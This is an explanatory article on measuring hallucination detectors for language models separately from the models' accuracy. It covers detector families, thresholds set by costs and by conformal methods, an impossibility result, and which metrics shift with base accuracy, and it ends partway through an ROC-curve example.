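# Evaluating hallucination detectors separately from the accuracy of language models

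## What does a hallucination detector do, and why does the model's accuracy not measure it?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination. A hallucination detector gives each of the model's answers a number, called the detector score, and flags the answer if the score is high enough. An operator can then withhold the flagged answer, send it to a human reviewer or show it with a warning.

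A model's accuracy is how often it answers correctly, which is separate from how well a detector tells its wrong answers from its correct ones. Many published scores blend the model's accuracy with the detector's performance.

### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" has two main senses, and the older one concerns a source text. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used the word for any statement that the source document does not support, even a true one. As models began to answer questions without a source document, people also came to use it for fluent statements that are false about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls the first sense faithfulness hallucination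 and the second factuality hallucination.

An answer can be a hallucination in the first sense but not the second, because it can contradict the passage the model was given and still be true. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is a fictional character with no real address.

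Studies that test detectors on question answering usually simplify by counting every wrong answer as a hallucination. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) defines a hallucination as any nonfactual content. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, plausible falsehoods, which excludes other errors such as spelling mistakes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) focuses on "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so the model may answer differently if asked again. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues still score their detector on whether it catches incorrect answers of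 every kind, including errors that a model repeats each time.

Evaluators must also decide how to treat refusals, since "I don't know" is neither correct nor a hallucination. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) drop such responses before computing any score in *OpenHalDet*, their benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. This leaves two classes of response, wrong and correct.

### Four families of detector

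The detectors that need the least computation use **token probabilities**. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", the probabilities may be nearly equal, so the next word is close to a guess. A simple score is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer, where p is the probability of the token that the model wrote. The value of −log p is 0.11 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.30 for a token with p = 0.1. The detector needs only one answer, but many commercial interfaces do not provide the probabilities.

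A second family measures **agreement between repeated samples**. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for a co-author's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, detects such disagreement by sampling more answers to the same prompt (20 in their experiments) and giving a sentence a high score when the other samples fail to support it. Semantic entropy, by Farquhar and colleagues, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. The score is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples. Ten phrasings of "Paris" form one group and score 0, while an even split between two cities scores log 2, or 0.69. These methods can work from text alone, but they need several generated answers for every one shown. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, they don't help when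 the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

**Classifiers on internal activations** use the numbers a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. Researchers record these activations for statements they know to be true or false, then train a small classifier to predict from them whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell built an early one, SAPLMA, in 2023. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained a small neural network on statements about five topics and tested it on a topic it had not seen. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler classifier, a weighted sum of the activations, to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Such detectors add little computation once trained, but they require labelled examples and access to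 the model's internals.

The last family uses **a second model as judge**. The judge receives the question and the proposed answer and returns a verdict. In the version that Bouchard and Chauhan tested, it may reply only "Correct", "Incorrect" or "I am not sure", which they convert to a confidence of 1, 0 or 0.5. This scale is the reverse of a detector score, in which higher means a hallucination is more likely. The judge can also be the same model in a fresh conversation. *HalluScan* (2026) notes that a judge, being a language model, also hallucinates, and that running it costs money.

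Some systems also check answers against outside evidence by splitting a text into claims and searching for support for each one. Obeso and colleagues consider this too slow to use while a model is writing, because one sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches.

None of these approaches is best in every case. Li and colleagues group detectors by whether they use only text, token probabilities, or internal activations. They compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with 0.5 as chance. On one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each group averaged 0.66. Two detectors in the activation group scored 0.75 and 0.57, so deeper access to the model evidently doesn't guarantee better detection by itself.

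### A thousand answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 700 correctly and 300 wrongly. Its base accuracy, the share of correct answers before any detector runs, is 0.70. A detector then flags 280 of the answers, of which 210 are wrong and 70 are correct.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (hallucinated) | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Correct | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

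Three rates come straight out of the table:

- The **detection rate** is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags: 210 / 300 = 0.70. Other names for it are true-positive rate, recall and sensitivity.
- The **false-alarm rate** is the share of correct answers that it flags: 70 / 700 = 0.10. Statisticians call it the false-positive rate.
- The **precision** is the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong: 210 / 280 = 0.75.

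The detection rate equals the base accuracy here only by coincidence. The detection rate is a share of the 300 wrong answers, while the base accuracy is a share of all 1,000 answers.

The terms "precision" and "recall" can mislead because some authors, including Bouchard and Chauhan, count correct answers as the class to find. Their precision is the share of unflagged answers that are correct, which in this table would be 630 / 720 = 0.875, and their recall would be 630 / 700 = 0.90. Neither figure is comparable with the 0.75 and 0.70 above.

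A detector's overall score depends partly on the model's accuracy. The detector is right about 210 wrong answers and 630 correct ones, so 84% of its verdicts are right. But a detector that never flags anything would be right 70% of the time, because 70% of the model's answers are correct. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) describes the same problem for a model questioned about its own knowledge. A model that gets 80% of a task right and always replies "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer looks 80% accurate about itself, even though it has no self-knowledge.

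### Two confusions

A more accurate model can have a worse hallucination detector, as a hypothetical example in Cacioli (2026), *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, shows. Model A reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right, so its average confidence matches its accuracy. But its wrong answers have the same score as its correct ones, so any confidence threshold flags every answer or none. Model B gets only 80% right, and reports 95% confidence when it is correct and 60% when it is wrong. Its average confidence of 88% is too high, but a threshold between 60% and 95% would flag every wrong answer and no correct ones.

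Real models show a milder version of this. Cacioli tested four open models on trivia questions and used token probabilities as the score. Llama-3-8B-Base answered 47.8% correctly, and its score had an AUROC of 0.847. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct answered 62.7% correctly, but its score had an AUROC of only 0.760, so the less accurate model had the better detector. This doesn't establish that weaker models generally have better detectors. An earlier version of the paper reported a perfect inverse ranking between accuracy and the informativeness of the score, but that ranking no longer held after Cacioli corrected errors in the grading of the answers. On a second set of questions, the corrected rank correlation was zero.

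The clearest evidence comes from holding the answers fixed and changing only the detector. Bouchard and Chauhan had Gemini 1.0 Pro, now an old model, solve arithmetic word problems from a dataset called SVAMP. Its base accuracy was 0.70, the same as in the example above. On these answers, the best detector based on repeated samples reached an AUROC of 0.88, while the best judge reached 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Bouchard and Chauhan note that newer judges might well do better. Still, the model's accuracy cannot explain the gap, because both detectors were tested on the same answers.

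The other confusion arises when someone withholds the flagged answers and reports the accuracy of the rest. In the example, 720 answers remain and 630 of them are correct, so accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.875. Much of that figure comes from the model's own accuracy rather than from the detector. Suppose a better model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and a useless detector flags one answer in ten at random. On average, the detector removes 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, so accuracy stays at 0.90. A comparison of the final accuracies alone would therefore rank the useless detector above the one in the example, which reached 0.875.

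The size of the rise in accuracy does not measure the detector's quality either. If the better model uses the original detector, with its detection rate of 0.70 and false-alarm rate of 0.10, the detector flags 70 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. That leaves 30 wrong and 810 correct, an accuracy of 0.964. The same detector added 17.5 points to the first model but adds only 6.4 to the second, because there are fewer errors to remove. If a company switches to the better model and adds the detector in the same release, accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.964, but 20 of those 26.4 points would have come from the new model alone.

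Published results have the same ambiguity. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, Bouchard and Chauhan raised Gemini's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.63 by dropping low-confidence answers. On SVAMP, another detector raised it from 0.70 to 0.85. The first gain is 35 points and the second is 15, but SVAMP left room for a gain of only 30. The filtered NQ-Open answers are also less accurate than the unfiltered SVAMP answers. To learn which detector better separates wrong answers from correct ones, one has to go back to the rows of the table.

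### Where the separation comes from

Judging the two parts separately is an older idea than language models. In machine learning it belongs to classification with a reject option, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) dates this to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's rule is to reject a case when the probability of its most likely class falls below a set threshold. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) divide such a system into a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which decides whether to release them. A rejector may filter questions before they reach the predictor, be part of the same model, or depend on the predictor's output, as the four families above do. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that this last kind works only as well as the confidence measure it relies on.

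Psychologists drew a similar distinction using signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer can tell two states apart from how readily they report one of them. In studies of confidence, Type-1 performance is accuracy on the task, and Type-2 sensitivity is the ability to monitor that accuracy (*Rescaling confidence*, 2026). A quiz player who gets half the questions wrong may still be very good at telling which of their answers are wrong.

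## How is the rule that flags an answer written down?

A detector assigns a score s(x, y), or s for short, to an answer y to a question x. The decision rule flags the answer when s(x, y) ≥ τ, where τ (tau) is a fixed threshold. Some detectors also use token probabilities, extra samples or activations to compute s, but the rule has the same form.

Papers differ on whether a high score means that an answer is probably wrong or probably correct. Bouchard and Chauhan use a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is high for answers that are probably correct, and flag an answer when its confidence is below τ. Subtracting either kind of score from 1 gives the other, so flagging confidence below 0.3 is the same as flagging detector scores above 0.7.

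A rule can also have several thresholds. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first score how much a model's repeated answers disagree. They pass the answer if the score is low and flag it if the score is high. Only for scores in between do they use a second model, because running it costs money. They sample answers from it, measure how far these disagree with the first model's answers, and compare the result with another threshold.

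Lowering τ can only add flags, so it never reduces the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. Consider a hypothetical detector that gives only three scores:

| Score | Share of wrong answers | Share of correct answers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6.00 |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

If the operator flags only high scores, the detection rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.10. Flagging medium scores as well raises these rates to 0.90 and 0.40. The AUROC is 0.825 in both cases, because it depends on how the detector ranks answers and not on the threshold. The operator therefore needs another basis for choosing the threshold, such as how much harm each kind of error does, a limit on false alarms, or a minimum detection rate.

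### Setting the threshold by costs

Suppose a false alarm costs c_false and a missed hallucination costs c_miss. Let p be P(wrong | s), the probability that an answer is wrong given its score. Flagging the answer costs (1 − p) × c_false on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the answer is correct. Passing it costs p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss).

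If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. The operator should then flag an answer that has an 85% chance of being correct, because its 15% chance of being wrong is above the cut-off.

Correct decisions can also have costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) derives a version with a cost for each of the four outcomes, for software that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Here, c_false is the extra cost of flagging a correct answer rather than passing it, and c_miss is the extra cost of passing a wrong answer rather than flagging it. If a human review costs $1 whether or not the answer is wrong, and a wrong answer that reaches the user costs $10, then c_false is 1, c_miss is 10 − 1 = 9, and the cut-off is again 0.10. In the heart study, the best cut-off falls from 0.381 to 0.218 as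 the assumed probability of stroke rises from 0.025 to 0.055, because the cost of a miss increases.

The formula requires a probability, but most detector scores are not probabilities. A semantic entropy of 0.69 does not mean the answer has a 69% chance of being wrong. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same formula to computer-security alerts, using calibrated probabilities. If a detector is calibrated, about 10% of the answers to which it assigns a 0.10 probability of error are wrong.

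The probability p also depends on the model's base accuracy, which I will write as A in the formulas below.

 

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong are

P(wrong | s) / P(correct | s) = r(s) × (1 − A) / A.

Here r(s) is the likelihood ratio: how common the score is among wrong answers, divided by how common it is among correct ones. The last column of the table above gives r(s) for the three scores. Flagging is cheaper when these odds exceed c_false / c_miss, so the rule becomes: flag when

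r(s) > (c_false / c_miss) × A / (1 − A).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a base accuracy of 0.70 gives a threshold of (1/9) × (0.70/0.30) = 0.26. The operator should then flag an answer even if its score is three times as common among correct answers as among wrong ones. The threshold rises to 1.00 at an accuracy of 0.90 and to 2.11 at 0.95, where the operator should flag an answer only if its score is more than twice as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

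For the three-score detector, this changes whether to flag medium scores, whose ratio is 1.00. The operator should flag them at an accuracy of 0.70 but not at 0.95. Suppose the more accurate model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and each missed wrong answer counts as 9 and each false alarm as 1. Flagging medium and high scores misses 5 wrong answers and causes 380 false alarms, for a total of 5 × 9 + 380 = 425. Flagging only high scores misses 20 and causes 95 false alarms, for a total of 275. An operator who upgrades the model but keeps the old threshold therefore ends up with a total 150 higher than necessary, although the detector ranks answers exactly as well as before.

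This calculation assumes that the score distributions for wrong answers and for correct answers both stay the same after the upgrade. But a better model's remaining errors may well be harder to spot.

*Removable Defects* (2026) traces the cost-based rule to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, and calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". It also cites a 2016 proof by Cortes and colleagues that, when the predictor comes from a restricted class, the best rule may not be a threshold on the predictor's own confidence. A simpler problem arises if r(s) does not rise steadily with s. A detector based on repeated samples gives its lowest score when a model repeats the same mistake every time. If such mistakes are common, answers with the lowest scores could be more likely to be wrong than those with slightly higher scores, and no single threshold on s would be best.

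The cost-based rule also needs a lot of information. According to *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025), the equivalent rule in sensor networks requires the probability of each state before any observation and the distribution of observations in each state. For a hallucination detector, these are the base accuracy and the two distributions of scores, which the operator has to estimate from labelled answers. The operator must also set a penalty for each error.

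### Capping the false-alarm rate

An operator who cannot say how harmful a miss is may still know how many false alarms users will tolerate. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson posed the classic form of this problem, which is to find the rule with the highest detection rate among all rules with a false-alarm rate of at most α. The best rule is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but the threshold now depends on α instead of the harm from each kind of error and the base accuracy.

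Researchers often choose the threshold using a set of labelled examples. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) suggests setting some samples aside, computing the detection and false-alarm rates at every threshold, and choosing the threshold with the highest detection rate among those that keep false alarms within the limit. Separate samples matter because tuning the threshold on the test data makes the detector look better than it is. *HALMES* (2026) applies the same principle to models that describe images, using the detector to trigger interventions as the model writes. A looser limit on false alarms led to more interventions but also more hallucination-related errors, so the default limit is strict.

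**Conformal p-values** give such a limit a guarantee. They require a calibration set, here a collection of answers already known to be correct. For a new answer, count how many of the n calibration answers score at least as high, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (1 + n).

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and 3 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then p = 4/100 = 0.04. With a limit of 0.05, the detector flags the answer.

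The guarantee holds because a correct new answer from the same source as the calibration answers is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the answers are ranked by score (ignoring ties). The detector flags it only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/100. This is true for any distribution of scores. The method needs at least 19 calibration answers to flag anything at the 0.05 limit, because with 18 the smallest possible p is 1/19, or 0.053.

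A p-value measures how unusual an answer's score would be if the answer were correct. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean that the answer has a 4% chance of being correct. Calculating that chance also requires the base accuracy and the scores of wrong answers.

### Combining several scores

Different detectors catch different errors, so an operator may want to use several at once. Flagging an answer whenever any of four scores has p ≤ 0.05 could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 0.20, because each score adds its own false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) corrects for this with a procedure from multiple testing, the branch of statistics for running many tests together.

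They sample 20 answers to a question and compute four scores, all of which measure disagreement among the samples. Two are versions of semantic entropy that group the answers by meaning in different ways. The "spectral eigenvalue" score treats the answers as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar answers, and estimates how far the network splits into separate groups. Lexical similarity measures how many words the answers share. The detector then works as follows:

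1. It computes a conformal p-value for each of the K scores, using a calibration set of questions that the model answers reliably.
2. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. It compares the j-th smallest with (j/K) × α / ((1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).
4. It flags the question if any p-value is at or below its limit.

The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K allows for scores that depend on one another, and ε is a small margin for the limited size of the calibration set. With four scores, α = 0.10 and a negligible ε, the sum is 2.08 and the four limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. Suppose the sorted p-values are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.20. The first two are above their limits, but the third is below 0.036, so the detector flags the question. Three moderately high scores together led to the flag, though none was extreme enough to do so alone.

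The theorem behind the method guarantees that, if the calibration set is large enough, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The required size depends on α, ε, δ and K, but not on the model or the questions. This guarantee is stronger than the one for a single p-value, which holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could give a higher rate.

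Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested four open models on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the four models at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
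| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

Combining the scores protects against choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA but the worst for all four on TriviaQA, while the combination was never far behind the best. But the combination was not clearly better than a good single score. The spectral eigenvalue score had a higher minimum than the combination on both datasets, though an operator might not have known in advance to pick it.

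A detector's threshold should be examined separately from its AUROC. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, lexical similarity had a respectable AUROC of 0.867 but caught only 30% of hallucinations when the threshold was set for a 10% false-alarm rate.

These detection rates do not test the theorem's guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli adjusted the limits empirically to reach a 10% false-alarm rate instead of using the formula's values, and they acknowledge that their 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee. The detector also flags questions, not individual answers. A question counts as correct if at least 18 of the 20 sampled answers share enough wording with the reference answer. A false alarm is therefore a flag on a question the model nearly always gets right, which is narrower than a flag on any correct answer.

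Even a perfect guarantee on false alarms does not ensure that the detector catches many hallucinations. A detector that flags 5% of answers at random meets a 5% limit on false alarms but catches only 5% of hallucinations. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli say they cannot guarantee a detection rate because they do not know how the scores of hallucinated answers are distributed.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

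To guarantee a detection rate, the operator calibrates the threshold on hallucinated answers instead of correct ones. Suppose the operator has 99 hallucinated answers and wants to catch at least 95% of hallucinations. The threshold is then the fifth-lowest score among the 99. A new hallucinated answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold and is missed is 5/100.

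The general method is **conformal risk control**. *CARE* (2026), which applies it to summaries of medical documents, states the theorem for any loss between 0 and 1 that never increases as the rule becomes stricter. Here the loss is 1 if the detector misses a hallucination and 0 if it catches it. The operator chooses the least strict rule for which

(total loss on the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

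The expected loss on a new case is then at most α. The added 1 stands for the new case, which the method assumes has the largest possible loss. With 99 hallucinated answers and α = 0.05, the calibration set may contain at most four misses, which again gives the fifth-lowest score as the threshold. The theorem also covers partial losses, such as the share of a summary's unsupported sentences that the detector misses.

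A "Type I error" means wrongly rejecting the default assumption, so which mistake it refers to depends on the default a paper chooses. For Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, the default is that the model answers correctly, so a Type I error would be a false alarm. In *FactTest*, Nie, Hou and colleagues (2025) promise to control the Type I error, but they define it as passing a hallucination as truthful. Their method therefore limits misses, which amounts to guaranteeing a detection rate.

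A guaranteed detection rate can be useless if the false-alarm rate is high. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector that measures how closely an answer resembles the documents the model was given, and set its threshold to catch 95% of hallucinations. In one test, Sinha created hallucinations by swapping answers between questions, and the detector caught 96% of them with no false alarms. In another, it caught 94.5% of the wrong answers ChatGPT had written for the HaluEval benchmark, but also flagged every correct answer.

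The detection rate was within one percentage point of the target in both tests, but on HaluEval the detector's score barely distinguished wrong answers from correct ones. Wrong answers averaged 0.332 and correct ones 0.302. To catch 95% of the wrong answers, the calibration procedure had to set the threshold at 0.060, compared with 0.474 in the swapped-answer test. Sinha notes that a detector can satisfy the guarantee by flagging every answer.

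The HaluEval hallucinations were detectable. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model acting as judge, caught 67% of them with a false-alarm rate of 7%. Sinha estimates that the resemblance score would have a false-alarm rate of about 78% at the same detection rate. Calibration can set the balance between detections and false alarms, but it cannot make the score better at distinguishing hallucinations from correct answers.

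### What the guarantees assume

Both kinds of conformal guarantee assume that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds if they all come from random draws from the same stream of questions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoFact* that real use often violates this assumption because the questions change over time.

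The guarantee is also an average over all questions. Suppose a detector catches 99% of a model's hallucinations about history and 91% of those about arithmetic. If the two kinds are equally common in the calibration set, the detector meets a 95% target. If users then ask only arithmetic questions, its detection rate falls to 91%, although neither the model nor the detector has changed. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li) describes the same weakness in methods that use one global threshold, which can protect too little on hard prompts and too much on easy ones.

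Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, ran tests with Llama-3-8B. They calibrated a detector on hallucinated answers from an equal mix of trivia and arithmetic questions, then varied the mix across 100 test sets. The detection rate was close to the target on average but varied widely between test sets. They reduced the variation by giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the question being tested. This weighting helps only if the calibration set contains similar questions.

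A change in base accuracy alone does not break either guarantee, because the false-alarm limit depends only on the scores of correct answers and the detection target only on the scores of hallucinated answers. The cost-based threshold does depend on the proportion of correct to hallucinated answers. An operator cannot always have both a low false-alarm rate and a high detection rate. With the three-score detector, a false-alarm limit of 0.10 allows a detection rate of only 0.60, and a detection rate of 0.90 requires a false-alarm rate of 0.40.

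A similar trade-off applies to a model's own knowledge. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) considers a model with limited memory that must accept true statements and reject false ones from a very large set of candidates. The paper proves that no threshold avoids this trade-off. With a stricter threshold, the model accepts fewer false statements but must either reject more true ones or use more memory.

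### Is automated detection possible at all?

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, ask whether any algorithm could detect hallucinations reliably. They model detection as a game between a detector and an adversary. The game has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements true in it. The adversary secretly picks one world, K, and the set G of statements that the language model produces. The model hallucinates if G contains any statement that is not in K.

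At each step, the adversary shows the detector one true statement. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every true one. The detector can also check whether particular statements are in G. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, all its guesses are right, though it doesn't have to know when it has reached that point.

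Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection can succeed exactly when an algorithm could work out from the same true statements which world it is in. E. Mark Gold introduced this problem, known as language identification in the limit, in 1967. Few lists of worlds allow such identification, and Dana Angluin determined exactly which ones do in 1980.

Detecting hallucinations is difficult because true statements can rule out a world where too few statements are true, but never one where too many are. In an example adapted from Gold's work, the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world n, only statements 1 to n are true, and in one further world all of them are true. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all are true.

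The adversary begins by showing the detector statement 1 over and over. This is consistent with world 1, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector makes the same guess, then moves on to statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has guessed infinitely many times that it does, so it never settles on the right verdict.

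Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which each world consists of the multiples of one number, and state that detection is impossible there. That is a mistake, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world. The mistake does not affect their theorem.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection becomes possible for every countable list of worlds if the detector also receives examples of errors. In this second version of the game, the adversary goes through all statements and correctly labels each one true or false. The detector checks whether the model produces any statement labelled false. If the model hallucinates, one of its false statements will turn up after finitely many steps, and otherwise the detector never raises an alarm.

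Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training detectors on errors that experts have labelled. The support is limited, because the detector in the proof never has to generalise to unlabelled answers, as a real detector must. It waits until the adversary labels one of the model's own errors. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, how much computation it takes, and whether the result still holds when some labels are wrong.

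The negative theorem also does not rule out useful detectors. Karbasi and colleagues argue that their simplifications make the task easier than in reality, since the game has no prompts, no errors in the data and no limit on time or computing power. But the game is harder in other ways, because the detector must judge the whole model without error and succeed whatever order the examples come in. Even a single false statement among billions counts as hallucination. A detector that catches 90% of wrong answers with a false-alarm rate of 10% would fail by this standard but could still be very useful. Real detectors can also use evidence that the game leaves out, such as token probabilities and activations.

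In one of their open questions, which is closer to practice, Karbasi and colleagues ask whether a detector could succeed if it only had to determine whether the density of hallucinations in a model's output exceeds a chosen level.

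## Which measures of detection stay fixed when the model's accuracy changes?

Suppose an operator replaces the model in the 1,000-answer example with one that answers 950 questions correctly and 50 wrongly. The detector works as well as before, so it still flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (hallucinated) | 35 | 15 | 50 |
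| Correct | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

With the old model, 70 of the 280 flags were false alarms. Now 95 of the 130 are. Some common measures of the detector fall as a result, one rises, and others do not move:

| Measure | Base accuracy 0.70 | Base accuracy 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
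| Precision | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Share of correct verdicts | 0.84 | 0.89 |

**Balanced accuracy** is the average of the detection rate and the share of correct answers that the detector leaves unflagged, here (0.70 + 0.90) / 2. **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate). F1 is high only if both are high. The **Matthews correlation coefficient** is the correlation between an answer being flagged and being wrong. It is 0 for a detector that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one.

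### Why some measures move

The detection rate is calculated only from wrong answers, and the false-alarm rate only from correct ones. Changing how many answers are in each group does not affect either rate. Balanced accuracy depends only on these two rates, so it stays fixed too.

Precision comes from the flagged column, which pools the two rows. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and A again for the base accuracy, the odds formula from the previous section becomes

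flagged wrong answers / flagged correct answers = (d / f) × (1 − A) / A.

The factor d / f describes the detector and is 7 for both models, while (1 − A) / A describes the model and falls from 0.43 to 0.05 as accuracy rises. The detector therefore catches three wrong answers per false alarm at the lower accuracy but only 0.37 at the higher.

The share of correct verdicts also pools the rows. It equals (1 − A) × d + A × (1 − f), a weighted average of 0.70 and 0.90. As the model improves, the weight on 0.90 grows, and the share rises from 0.84 to 0.89 although the detector is no better. A detector that flags nothing would score 0.95 on the new model. By this measure, flagging helps only if more than half of the flags are right, which for this detector requires a base accuracy below 0.875.

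As before, this assumes that the better model's remaining errors are no harder to spot.

*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls F1 particularly useful when one class is much rarer than the other. F1 reveals false alarms that the share of correct verdicts hides, but it means little without the hallucination rate. A detector that flags every answer has a detection rate of 1 and a precision equal to the hallucination rate, so its F1 is 0.46 at a base accuracy of 0.70 and 0.10 at 0.95.

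The hallucination rate can even decide which of two detectors has the higher F1. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested language models as detectors of hallucinated bibliographic references, on a test set where 54% of the references were hallucinated. GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the hallucinated references with a false-alarm rate of 41%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. GPT-5.1 had the higher F1, at 0.77 against 0.63. Flagging every reference would have scored 0.70, more than Gemini. But Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic hallucination rate for papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, the same detection and false-alarm rates give GPT-5.1 an F1 of 0.08 and Gemini 0.24. They therefore compare detectors mainly by their detection and false-alarm rates, and use F1 only within a single set of references.

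The Matthews coefficient is less misleading because its chance level is stable. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored random predictions on mixes of the two classes from 99:1 to 1:99. The average coefficient stayed at chance on every mix, while the average F1 changed with the mix. The coefficient still depends on the model's accuracy, though, since it drops from 0.61 to 0.39 for the detector above.

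### Building the ROC curve from seven answers

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on the mix of answers, but they depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis), with one point for each threshold.

The table lists seven answers, three wrong and four correct, in order of detector score. Each row gives the rates when the threshold equals that answer's score, so the detector flags that answer and every answer above it.

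| Score | Answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 1/1 |
| 0.7 | Correct | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | Wrong | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | Wrong | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0.3 | Correct | 1 | 2/4 | 3/5 |
| 0.2 | Correct | 1 | 3/4 | 3/6 |
| 0.1 | Correct | 1 | 1 | 3/7 |

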